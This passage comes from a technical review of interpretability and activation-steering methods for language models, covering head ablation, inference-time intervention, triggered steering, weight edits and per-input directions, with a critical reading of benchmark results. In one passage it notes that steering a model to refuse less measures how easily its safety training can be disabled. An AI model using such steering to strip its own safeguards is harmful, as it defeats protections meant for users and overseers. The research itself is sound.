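Suppose that in normal use a head's output along some direction always lies between 4 and 6, and the variation has no effect on the answer. A later neuron becomes active only when the value falls below 3. Setting the head's output to zero activates the neuron, which adds noise to the residual stream and spoils the answer. The head would appear essential, although replacing its output with a constant 5 would have done no harm.

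Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name was present but removed which name was right. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* reports that its method had to retain more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation to keep a reduced model working.

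For a typical component, most of the harm that Li and Janson measured from zero ablation disappeared when they used the least harmful constant instead. If $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the model's normal output on input $x$ and $\mathcal{M}_h(x,a)$ its output with head $h$ fixed at $a$, they chose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathcal{M}_h(x,a),\,\mathcal{M}(x)\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The search starts from the head's average output and follows the gradient. The table shows how closely each replacement's ranking of components on the name task matches the ranking from a more careful test, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

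| Replacement | Rank correlation with the careful test |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Output on another prompt | 0.828 |
| Average output | 0.825 |
| Optimised constant | 0.907 |

Zeroing therefore exaggerates the importance of components and also changes their ranking. The choice of replacement value also matters when researchers remove many components at once. With only 1,000 connections between components left intact, the best reduced model using optimised constants had 62% less error than the best using averages, and 88% less than the best using outputs from other prompts.

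Replacing a head's output with an optimised constant doesn't prevent self-repair, since later heads can still compensate for the missing information. The method removes much of the error that makes a head look more important than it is, but self-repair can still make the head look less important.

### What this means for a fixed mask

A mask that barely changes a behaviour may have the right heads on its list but lack their backups. Gong and colleagues offer a way to find the missing ones:

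1. Remove each remaining head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Switch off the first group of heads, then remove each remaining head again.
3. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

On the name task, this ranking placed a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues started from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method depends on finding the right first group. Evidence from other tasks is weaker, with an average correlation across 12 tests of only 0.12 between the ranking and how much repair each head performed. Learned masks avoid part of the problem because training switches heads off together and measures the behaviour with any compensation already in place.

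A mask can also appear to work because it damages the model. If the effect disappears when a developer repeats the test with average outputs instead of zeros, it was probably due to damage. The developer could also use optimised constants in the mask, but should fit them to ordinary text, because constants fitted to prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour would preserve as much of that behaviour as possible.

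Because self-repair varies from token to token, a constant mask can suppress a behaviour on one prompt and leave most of it in place on another. An average success rate would hide this difference.

A model can also compensate during further training. Li, Tai and colleagues found that fixing heads' attention patterns halfway through training harmed the model far less than fixing them afterwards. Their experiment differs from removing heads to suppress a behaviour, because the heads still passed on information and the aim was to preserve the model's abilities. But the result shows how well the rest of a model can adapt, so a developer who trains a masked model further should test the mask again.

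## Is it better to steer heads always or only when needed?

Steering heads on every input can correct some answers but spoil others that were already right. A conditional intervention is meant to avoid this damage, but it may miss inputs that need correcting and act on others that don't. Which works better depends mainly on how common the problem is and how much harm unnecessary steering does.

### A constant push towards truthful answers

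Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced a form of fixed head steering that later methods still use as their baseline. They worked with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and with LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads. The method has four steps:

1. Rank the heads with truthfulness probes and keep the top 48.
2. For each of these heads, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true answers. This gives a direction $\theta$, scaled to length 1.
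3. Measure $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction.
4. Add the same multiple of $\theta$ to the head's output at every generated token.

If $z$ is the head's output before the matrix $W_O$, the steered output is

$$\tilde o^{l,h} = \bigl(z^{l,h} + \beta\,\sigma_{l,h}\,\theta_{l,h}\bigr)\,W_O^{l,h}$$

with a strength $\beta$ of 15 in the main experiments. Genadi and colleagues' steering against sycophancy has the same form.

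The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Steering raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5% in LLaMA-7B. In two instruction-tuned versions of the model, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% (Alpaca) and from 51.5% to 74.0% (Vicuna). Steering in random directions barely helped. Putting example questions and answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt raised the score to 49.5%, more than steering did, and combining the two raised it to 51.4%.

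Constant steering raised Vicuna's truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but judging by its scores, informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Steering also made LLaMA-7B worse at predicting ordinary web text, where nothing needed correcting. The model's prediction loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48, which corresponds to about 38% higher perplexity.

Static steering adds almost no computation. The vectors added to the heads never change, so those in each layer sum to one constant vector, which a developer can store in the model's existing bias terms.

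Results on other tests conflict. Li, Patel and colleagues found small gains on three of them, including a rise from 35.7% to 40.2% on the MMLU exam. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) used the method as a baseline in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* and found losses in three newer models. The table shows accuracy in percent, without and with steering.

| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice mathematics |
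|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.3 → 59.0 | 73.7 → 66.7 | 44.9 → 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 → 70.4 | 84.7 → 78.6 | 56.8 → 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 50.8 → 48.9 | 70.5 → 63.8 | 40.0 → 24.5 |

Accuracy on a reading comprehension test hardly changed. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, so more careful tuning might have reduced the losses.

### When a trigger is worth having

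A short calculation shows when it pays to steer selectively. Suppose a share $p$ of inputs needs correction. The intervention gains $g$ on each of these, on average, and costs $c$ on each of the others. If it is always on, the net gain per input is

$$pg-(1-p)c$$

Now add a trigger that detects a share $t$ of the inputs that need correction and fires by mistake on a share $f$ of the rest. The net gain becomes

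$$ptg-(1-p)fc$$

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the trigger is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)(1-f)\,c \;>\; p(1-t)\,g$$

The left side is the damage that the trigger prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost on the inputs it misses.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, let 10% of inputs need correction, with $g=0.5$, $t=0.9$ and $f=0.05$. If an unnecessary push costs 0.02, conditional steering wins by 0.0441 to 0.032. If it costs only 0.002, always-on steering wins by 0.0482 to 0.0449. The two are equal at a cost of about 0.006. This break-even cost depends heavily on how common the problem is:

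| Share of inputs that need correction | Conditional steering wins if an unnecessary push costs more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.47 |

Steering only when a trigger detects a problem is better if the problem is rare, even when unnecessary steering does only slight damage. But if the problem is very common, a trigger that misses a tenth of cases is worse than always steering, unless unnecessary steering does nearly as much harm as necessary steering does good.

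The formula assumes that both versions steer equally strongly. In practice, a trigger may allow stronger steering, because the side effects reach fewer inputs. Making the trigger more sensitive raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

### CREST: steering after every reasoning step

Reasoning models often double-check needlessly, so this behaviour is a good candidate for always-on steering. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present CREST, a method that reduces it. They split the model's reasoning into steps at each blank line, and label a step "non-linear" if it contains a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They then use probes to find the heads whose outputs best distinguish the two kinds of step. For each of these heads, they average the outputs at the end of non-linear steps and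 remove some noise to get a direction $v$ of length 1.

While the model reasons, CREST removes the part of each selected head's output that lies along $v$ at the end of every step, then restores the output's original length:

$$\tilde z = \frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert z-(z^\top v)v\rVert}\,\bigl(z-(z^\top v)v\bigr)$$

For example, if $z=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, removing the first coordinate leaves $(0,4)$, and rescaling gives $(0,5)$.

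Zhang and colleagues call this adaptive, and the amount removed does depend on the head's current output. But CREST always uses the same heads (about 38% of the total) and directions, and it intervenes after every step, whether or not the model was about to double-check needlessly.

In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, CREST cut the average length of solutions to MATH-500 problems from 4,020 to 2,661 tokens, while accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%. On harder competition problems from 2022 to 2024, length fell from 13,709 to 9,488 tokens and accuracy stayed at 44.4%. In Qwen3-30B, length on the same competition problems fell by only 8.6%. The largest gain in accuracy, from 72.5% to 90.0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was on a test of only 40 problems, so it amounts to seven more correct answers.

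As a control, the researchers applied an earlier version of the edit to the heads with the lowest probe accuracy, and the number of reasoning steps barely changed. They didn't compare CREST with a version that acts only on some steps. Because accuracy held up, unnecessary steering seems to do little harm on average, though CREST may still suppress a useful check on some problems. CREST adds very little computation per token and saves more overall by shortening the reasoning.

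### Checking the answer and rewinding

For truthfulness, a trigger could wait until an answer starts to go wrong. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, did this by running truthfulness probes while the model writes. They tested the method mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 24 heads. After each token, it averages the probes' estimates that the answer is going wrong:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{(l,h)}\bigl(1-p_{l,h}(z_t^{l,h})\bigr)$$

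Here $k$ is the number of heads and $p_{l,h}$ is the probability of truthfulness from each head's probe. If $d_t$ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.4 or 0.5, the method deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them while adding each probe's direction to its head with strength $\beta d_t$. Rewinding matters because the model builds on the text it has already written, including any false claim.

The method runs its checks from the tenth token until it first intervenes, then applies a constant push until the answer is complete. It therefore adapts once per answer, setting when steering starts and how strong it is.

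The table compares several versions on TruthfulQA. The first score again combines truthfulness and informativeness, and the second is the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model assigns the highest probability to the best true answer.

| Version | Open-ended answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 | 33.4 |
| Always on, fixed strength | 76.1 | 38.3 |
| Triggered, fixed strength | 82.1 | 43.0 |
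| Triggered, adaptive strength | 80.6 | 48.7 |
| Triggered, adaptive strength, no rewinding | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Decided from the question alone | 72.6 | 41.9 |

With fixed strength, steering only when triggered seems to add about six points to the score for open-ended answers. Adapting the strength helped on multiple choice but slightly lowered the open-ended score. The full method gave about as many truthful answers as always-on steering (93.9% against 94.5%) but a larger share of informative ones (85.8% against 80.6%).

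However, the always-on row has the same scores as the paper's run of Inference-Time Intervention, so it may also differ from the adaptive method in which heads it steers and how strongly. Setting the adaptive method's threshold to zero gives a closer comparison. The method then rewinds and steers every answer at the first check, but still adapts the strength. This version scored 78.2, which is 2.4 points below the 80.6 at a threshold of 0.4. That gap could be due to chance, because the score fell to 74.0 at a threshold of 0.2 and returned to 78.2 at 0.3.

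The trigger may also have been unselective. At a threshold of 0.4, it fired on 407 answers. Cheng and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation, which splits the 817 questions into halves of about 408, so if the count covers one half, the trigger fired on nearly every answer. Yet 67% of the answers were already truthful without steering. In the earlier formula, $f$ would then be close to 1, and the method's advantage would have to come from something other than leaving good answers alone.

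Without rewinding, the method scored below the unsteered model, which Cheng and colleagues take as evidence that steering after a detected error comes too late. This result is also hard to interpret, because the full method scored only 54.9 at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, where it should rarely act and so should score about the same as the unsteered model. The unsteered run may have differed in some other way, which would make comparisons between versions of the method more reliable than comparisons with that run.

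Rewinding makes the model generate ten extra tokens per intervention, and the probes add little computation because they read values the model has already computed. Waiting for the complete answer and then rewriting it from the start raised the open-ended score to 82.0, but roughly doubled the computation for each rewritten answer. An application that shows text as the model writes it would need to hold back the latest ten tokens, or users would see some of them disappear.

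### Acting when a head drifts

A long solution to a mathematics problem may be correct for many steps before the first mistake. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, therefore check selected heads at every token and correct them only at the tokens where they drift towards a region associated with errors. To find that region, they:

1. sample up to eight solutions to each training problem and keep the problems with at least one right and one wrong solution;
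2. subtract each head's average output on the right solutions from its average on the wrong ones, separately for each problem, which removes most of what depends on the topic;
3. find the few directions that account for most of the variation in these differences, and store them as the rows of a matrix $B$;
4. select the one or three heads that best separate right from wrong solutions on problems not used in the earlier steps.

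With $\mu$ as the head's average output over all correct solutions, the drift at token $t$ is

$$d_t=\lVert B(z_t-\mu)\rVert^2$$

If $d_t$ exceeds the head's threshold, the method replaces $z_t$ with

$$\tilde z_t = z_t-\beta\,B^\top B(z_t-\mu)$$

where $\beta$ is at most 1. Suppose $z_t-\mu$ is $(3,4)$ and the only error direction is the first axis. The drift is 9. With a threshold of 4 and $\beta=1$, the correction changes $(3,4)$ to $(0,4)$. With a threshold of 10, the method does nothing.

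The threshold is a percentile of the drift in correct solutions, so some tokens in correct solutions always set off the trigger. At the 99th percentile, for example, a head would trigger about five times in a typical correct solution of 500 tokens. The method can therefore alter most correct solutions, though only at a few points, even when the false-alarm rate per token is low.

The next table gives the percentage of problems solved. The fixed version is Inference-Time Intervention with directions from right and wrong solutions.

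| Model | Steering | MATH-500 | GSM8K | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 47.8 | 86.0 | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| | Fixed | 49.8 | 85.5 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| | Drift-triggered | 53.0 | 86.7 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | None | 61.4 | 89.9 | 56.0 | 58.7 |
| | Fixed | 64.6 | 91.3 | 46.3 | 55.7 |
| | Drift-triggered | 64.8 | 91.3 | 60.4 | 60.4 |

The drift-triggered method matched or beat fixed steering in every column. The clearest difference was on HumanEval, where fixed steering lowered Gemma's score by almost ten points. But the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in all eight comparisons. A paired test comparing results problem by problem would be more sensitive, since both methods attempted the same problems.

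The lead on MATH-500 with Llama also depends on the settings. Two of the six reported adaptive settings, both with $\beta=1$, gave 53.0%. The other four gave 49.2% to 50.2%, close to the 49.8% from the best of nine fixed settings. None of the six did worse than no steering, whereas the strongest fixed push lowered accuracy to between 21% and 31%. Part of this robustness comes from the form of the adaptive correction, which can at most remove the error component, while a constant push has no such limit.

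These experiments don't isolate the effect of the trigger. The method differs from fixed steering both in when it acts and in how it computes the correction, and Li, Guruprasad and colleagues didn't test the correction without the trigger. CREST, which they describe as a fixed method, removes a component from head outputs in a similar way, but they didn't measure its performance.

In a test on generating molecules with GPT-OSS-20B, fixed steering and drift-triggered steering each did better on one measure. Fixed steering raised the share of chemically valid molecules from 50.4% to 57.8%, compared with 54.8% for drift-triggered steering. But fixed steering slightly weakened the molecules' predicted binding to a target protein, while drift-triggered steering slightly strengthened it.

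The checks add almost no computation in a model with billions of parameters. Comparing the 128-number outputs of three heads with four error directions takes about 1,500 multiplications per token. Preparation takes more work because the method needs many sampled solutions and a way to mark them right or wrong.

### Deciding from the prompt

Before the model starts to answer, Conditional Activation Steering compares the prompt's activations with a stored vector for a condition, such as a harmful request. It steers the residual stream only if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. This takes little compute and suits problems that can be detected from the prompt, but a question alone doesn't show whether the model will answer it truthfully. When Cheng and colleagues ran this method on TruthfulQA, it scored 58.3, compared with 66.5 without steering. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering,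 another residual-stream method, varies the steering strength with the context instead of switching steering on or off.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured whether a trigger of this kind reduces side effects. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, using five residual-stream methods. Making a model refuse less is a test of how easily someone could disable its safety training. They then tested the steered models on 18 datasets, covering subjects such as sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. Their measure of side effects is

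$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\bigl(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\bigr)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the steered category. Changes of +3 and −4 points on two datasets give about 3.5. Improvements count as side effects too, because the aim is to change only the chosen behaviour.

Siu and colleagues compared three settings:

- **Filtered:** steering is always on, but they discard any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much.
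- **Unfiltered:** steering is always on, with whichever layer and strength work best on the target behaviour.
- **Conditional:** they again drop the filter, but steer only if the prompt passes the similarity check.

Comparing the conditional setting with the unfiltered one isolates the trigger's effect, whereas the filtered setting differs from the conditional one in two ways. Removing the filter often more than doubled the side effects. For refusal, adding the trigger brought them back to near the filtered level without making the steering less effective. For hallucination, the conditional setting was usually the most effective of the three and added only minor side effects. Here the trigger kept the side effects of stronger steering acceptable, a benefit the formula leaves out.

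The trigger failed for bias because the prompts in the bias tests resemble ordinary instructions, so it fired too often on inputs that needed no steering. For other behaviours, it did not remove all side effects. Conditionally steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting its source text still made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral questions.

The trigger may also face easier cases in the benchmark than in real use, because a request for help with a crime looks very different from a physics question. A trigger against sycophancy would have to distinguish a user's mistaken correction from a valid one, and the two can have almost the same wording.

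### Building the correction into the weights

If an always-on push does little harm, a developer can make it permanent. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, convert steering directions into small weight changes in individual heads and feed-forward neurons. For each attention or feed-forward block, they first compute a direction $v$ by subtracting the block's average output on responses without the desired behaviour from its average on responses with it. They then take each head's output matrix $W$ and its average input $\mu$ to that matrix, and measure how well the head's average output lines up with $v$:

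$$s=\cos(v,\,W\mu)$$

The size of the edit is

$$\lambda=\operatorname{sign}(s)\,\frac{\max(|s|-a,\,0)}{b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. With $a=0.16$ and $b=0.04$, a head with $s=0.20$ gets an edit of 1, one with $s=-0.20$ gets −1, and one with $s=0.10$ stays as it was. Finally, with $\hat v$ as the direction $v$ scaled to length 1, they add this matrix to $W$:

$$\Delta W=\lambda\,\hat v\,\frac{(W^\top \hat v)^\top}{\lVert W^\top \hat v\rVert}$$

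Multiplying this out shows that the edit scales the head's contribution along $\hat v$ by a fixed factor of $1+\lambda/\lVert W^\top\hat v\rVert$ and leaves its contribution in every other direction unchanged. The edited weights are the same for every input, but the size of the push depends on how much the head already contributes along $\hat v$. If the head contributes nothing along $\hat v$ for some input, the edit adds nothing, whereas Inference-Time Intervention would add its usual amount.

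In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edits raised the refusal rate under two kinds of jailbreak attack from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy on mathematics, coding and commonsense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model preferred the true answer rose from 40.3% to 53.1%, and accuracy on the other tasks fell from 65.8% to 62.7%.

At equal accuracy on ordinary tasks, the fixed edits beat the best of three steering methods by an average of 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. One of the three, ODESteer, adapts its steering to the model's current state, but it acts on a single layer, while the edits are spread over heads and neurons throughout the model. A fixed change can evidently beat an adaptive one if it is better placed, but this comparison doesn't show how well an adaptive version of the same edits would do.

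The edits also blocked more jailbreaks than constant steering did at a similar rate of needless refusal. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 60.1% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. The edits and constant steering at a moderate strength each raised this to about 66%, but the share of jailbreaks resisted was 28 percentage points higher with the edits.

For safety and truthfulness, most of the useful edits were in a small number of attention heads. For shorter reasoning, they were mostly in feed-forward neurons, and editing heads alone had little effect. CREST did shorten reasoning by steering only heads, so there may be more than one way to shorten it, or the difference may come from the models used.

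An edited model needs no extra computation and runs on standard software, whereas steering during generation can be difficult to combine with that software. But the edits apply to every request, so a developer who wanted them only for some requests would have to keep two copies of the model or change the weights between requests.

The Llama-2 results give a rough idea of when permanent edits are worthwhile. The edits improved results on jailbreaks by 38.3 points and lowered them on ordinary tasks by 7.5 points. If a blocked jailbreak is worth as much as one correct answer, the edits are worthwhile only when jailbreaks make up more than 16% of requests. That threshold falls to about 1% if a blocked jailbreak is worth 20 correct answers.

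## Does fitting the heads or the direction to each input help?

A trigger controls only whether a method intervenes. A method can also choose its heads or its steering direction for each input. Several teams report gains from this, but their fixed baselines were often less well tuned than the adaptive methods, and one method that looks adaptive applies a fixed multiplier.

### A "dynamic" vector from a constant multiplier

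Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, argue that a fixed vector may push some inputs the wrong way. Their method, SADI, builds the vector from the input's own activations:

1. Run the model on training questions followed by a right answer and then by a wrong one, and average the differences between the activations at the last token.
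2. Make a mask $M$ that is 1 for the elements with the largest average differences and 0 for the rest. The elements can be heads, feed-forward neurons or entries of the residual stream.
3. For a new input with activations $A$, use

$$A' = A + \delta\,(A \odot M)$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The added vector $\delta(A\odot M)$ is different for every input, which is why the paper calls it dynamic. But where $M$ is 1, the update is

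$$A' = A + \delta A = (1+\delta)\,A$$

and where $M$ is 0, nothing changes. SADI therefore puts a constant gate of $1+\delta$ on a fixed list of elements. With $\delta=3$, a head output of $(2,1)$ becomes $(8,4)$ and one of $(-1,3)$ becomes $(-4,12)$. The size of the change depends on the input, as it does with any gate, but the heads and the gate value don't. By the definition used here, SADI is a static intervention, although *Where to Steer* (2026), which picks a layer for each input, lists it among input-dependent methods. SADI couldn't solve the Canberra example, where no pair of constant gates got both inputs right.

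On seven multiple-choice tests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the version for heads averaged 70.08%. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), the standard fixed push, averaged 67.72%, and the model without intervention averaged 64.85%. The same rule averaged 67.24% when applied to neurons and 66.14% when applied to the residual stream, both below ITI.

Wang, Yang and Peng also tested two variants on five tasks. One multiplies randomly chosen heads, and the other adds a fixed vector, the average difference from step 1, to the heads SADI selects.

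| Test | No intervention | SADI | Random heads | SADI's heads, fixed vector | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 70.80 | 78.80 | 72.40 | 71.20 | 77.20 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 65.06 | 79.75 | 71.87 | 69.42 | 68.50 |
| Winogrande (fill in the blank) | 50.91 | 53.04 | 52.88 | 52.56 | 52.80 |
| SST2 (positive or negative) | 88.63 | 92.20 | 91.48 | 91.43 | 91.38 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 41.60 | 44.00 | 42.90 | 41.50 | 42.80 |

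SADI beat its fixed-vector variant on every test, but the variant was probably poorly tuned. ITI, which also adds fixed vectors to selected heads, scored six points higher than the variant on COPA. The researchers tuned ITI's strength and number of heads, but they don't mention choosing a new strength for the variant. A strength that suits a head's whole output may be far too weak for an average difference, which can be much smaller.

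ITI is therefore the fairer baseline. SADI beat it by 11 points on StoryCloze but by at most 1.6 on the other four tests. SADI's average lead on the seven multiple-choice tests was 2.4 points, or 0.9 without StoryCloze.

Gaps this small are hard to interpret because SADI is very sensitive to its settings. Multiplying two heads by 36 gave the 78.8% on COPA, but multiplying four heads by the same amount gave 0%. Guessing between COPA's two options would give 50%, so the model had presumably stopped producing valid answers. The paper shows 25 combinations of strength and number of heads for each of four tests, and SADI's reported score is always the best of the 25. This suggests the researchers chose the settings using the test questions, which would make its scores too high. ITI's scores may have the same problem. On TruthfulQA, where SADI raised the combined score for truthful and informative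 answers from 66.5% to 76.6%, the researchers used all 817 questions both to choose the heads and to test them.

SADI's results suggest that amplifying a few well-chosen heads can work at least as well as pushing them in a fixed direction. One possible reason is that a multiplier, like the weight edits in Steer2Edit, has little effect when a head's output is small. The results don't show that adapting the intervention to the input helps.

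### Why one average direction can miss

ITI gives each head a single average direction, which can fail if the head's outputs form several groups. Suppose a head's output has two coordinates and there are two equally large groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output on false answers | (3, 4) | (3, −4) |
| Typical output on true answers | (6, 8) | (6, −8) |
| Push needed | (3, 4) | (3, −4) |
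| False answers after the average push, (3, 0) | (6, 4) | (6, −4) |

The second coordinates cancel in the average, so the average push leaves each group 4 units from its target, compared with 5 before steering. The right push for each group would bring it to its target. The wrong push is worse than none, because it moves group 1 to (6, 0), 8 units from its target. If a rule picks the right push with probability $q$, the average remaining distance is $8(1-q)$, so the rule does better than the average push only if it is right more than half the time.

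Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, built a method for this situation. It ranks heads with probes, as ITI does, and then prepares several directions for each selected head:

1. Sort the head's outputs on true answers into $n$ clusters, and do the same for false answers, with $n$ between 2 and 6.
2. Pair each false cluster with one true cluster. Each pair gives a direction from the false centre to the true one. Of all possible pairings, keep the one whose directions are most alike, measured by their average cosine similarity.
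3. At each token, choose one of the $n$ directions and add it to the head's output with a fixed strength.

In the example, step 2 keeps the pushes shown in the table, which have a cosine similarity of −0.28. The other pairing gives (3, −12) and (3, 12), which have a cosine similarity of −0.88.

There are two versions of step 3. The nearest-cluster version finds the cluster centre closest to the head's current output $a$ and uses that cluster's direction. The min-perp version uses the direction $v$ with the smallest component perpendicular to $a$:

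$$\left\lVert\, v-\frac{v^\top a}{a^\top a}\,a \,\right\rVert$$

The method picks the push with the smaller component perpendicular to $a$, which is meant to preserve as much of the output's original meaning as possible. For $a=(3,4)$, that component is 0 for the push (3, 4) and 4.8 for (3, −4), so the method picks (3, 4).

### What IDEEA's comparisons show

IDEEA and ITI differ mainly in the direction they use, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether adapting the direction to each input helps. The table gives the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, in percent. It also includes Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), which edits the residual stream by keeping components associated with true answers and removing those associated with false ones. SEA is also a fixed method, because it applies the same rule to every input.

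| Model | No steering | ITI | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | **87.3** | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | **83.5** | 79.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7 | **81.0** | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 72.7 | **81.5** |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.5 | **77.0** | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 27.1 | **57.2** |

Min-perp did better than ITI on four models and slightly worse on two. Wang, Li and colleagues report average relative gains over no steering of 34.2% for min-perp, 28.5% for nearest-cluster, 17.4% for SEA and 16.2% for ITI. Half of min-perp's average gain comes from Gemma-2-2B, whose low starting score makes the percentage large. Without that model, the average gain is about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA. Adapting the direction therefore seems to improve on ITI, but it isn't clearly better than SEA, another fixed method.

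The researchers also tried more settings for each version of IDEEA (45) than for ITI (nine), because they varied the number of clusters as well as the head count and strength. As with selecting heads, picking the best of 45 noisy scores exaggerates the result more than picking the best of nine. The scores in the table avoid this bias because the researchers chose settings on four fifths of the test questions and scored them on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times.

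But this can't help if the range of settings doesn't suit the baseline. Min-perp's largest lead over ITI was in Llama-2-7B. With one setting for all the test questions, ITI did best there with the fewest heads and the weakest push allowed, and it still scored below the unsteered model. An even weaker push might have done better. In three other models, ITI did best with the strongest push allowed, which was 6, whereas the original work on ITI used 15. IDEEA also reached these limits in some models, so it is unclear how much wider ranges would change the comparison.

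Giving the method more freedom in choosing directions lowered its scores. In one variant, each input could combine any false cluster with any true one, which allows $n^2$ directions instead of $n$. This variant scored lower than nearest-cluster in all six models, by 3.3 points on average. Another variant also let the number of clusters differ between heads, and scored another 4.1 points lower on average. It averaged about 66%, the same as ITI, so choosing a direction for each input helped only when the method restricted the directions available.

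Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed direction tends to push chat models towards refusals, which count as truthful but uninformative. Their figures don't clearly support this. In Llama-2-7B, ITI raised the share of uninformative answers from 37.0% to 45.1%, but refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6%. In Llama-3-8B, 27.6% of answers under ITI were uninformative and only 0.3% were refusals. Min-perp did reduce uninformative answers to 15.2% and refusals to 8.1% in Llama-2-7B.

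In the IDEEA paper's plots, steering in several directions also covers the region of true answers better than steering in one. The main example is one head in Llama-2-7B. The additional examples are the heads where IDEEA's advantage on this measure was largest, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

Two further tests on Llama-3-8B measured how often steering turned left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones, and how often the model replied safely to prompts designed to provoke toxic answers. The figures are percentages.

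| | No steering | ITI | Min-perp | Nearest-cluster | Best other fixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion changed as intended | 12.0 | 36.6 | 50.6 | 46.2 | 45.6 |
| Safe reply | 74.0 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 91.7 |

The best version of IDEEA beat ITI on both tests, but the best version differed between them. The last column shows a constant push on one layer's residual stream for opinions, and a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into features, for safe replies. Using such a feature changed only 0.2% of opinions. On a money-splitting game that measured traits such as competitiveness, nearest-cluster had a larger average gain than ITI, and min-perp had a smaller one. The researchers chose the settings for this game using all the responses, so IDEEA's extra settings could have given it an advantage.

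The extra computation IDEEA needs is too small to be a serious objection to it. Comparing each of 96 heads with its 12 cluster centres takes about 150,000 multiplications per token, while the model itself takes billions. Preparation requires running the model once per training example, and the clustering takes under half an hour on an ordinary processor for each number of clusters tried.

IDEEA finds its clusters in the unsteered model, but steering an early head changes what later heads receive, so the clusters may no longer fit the later heads' outputs. The paper acknowledges this limit but does not measure how much those outputs shift.

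### Choosing a direction by subject in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. To reduce these errors, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sort training questions into four groups by meaning and compute a truthfulness vector for each group. For each new question, a separate text model finds the most similar group, and the method adds that group's vector to selected heads. It also adds a fixed vector meant to increase the model's use of the image. The choice of truthfulness vector depends on the text of the question, whereas IDEEA's direction depends on the head's current output.

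The fixed control merges the four truthfulness vectors into one. In both models tested, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and QwenVL-7B, the matched vector did better than the merged one on four kinds of question from the MME benchmark, which cover objects' existence, number, position and colour. On the position questions, QwenVL scored lower with the merged vector than without steering.

This is a more direct test than a comparison with an unrelated method. But for their own method, the researchers tried six head counts and up to 11 values for each of two strengths, and they don't mention a separate search for the merged vector. The merged vector may also be shorter than the vectors that went into it, because opposing components cancel, in which case it would give a weaker push at the same strength. The researchers tried two to five groups, and using four worked best on MME itself.

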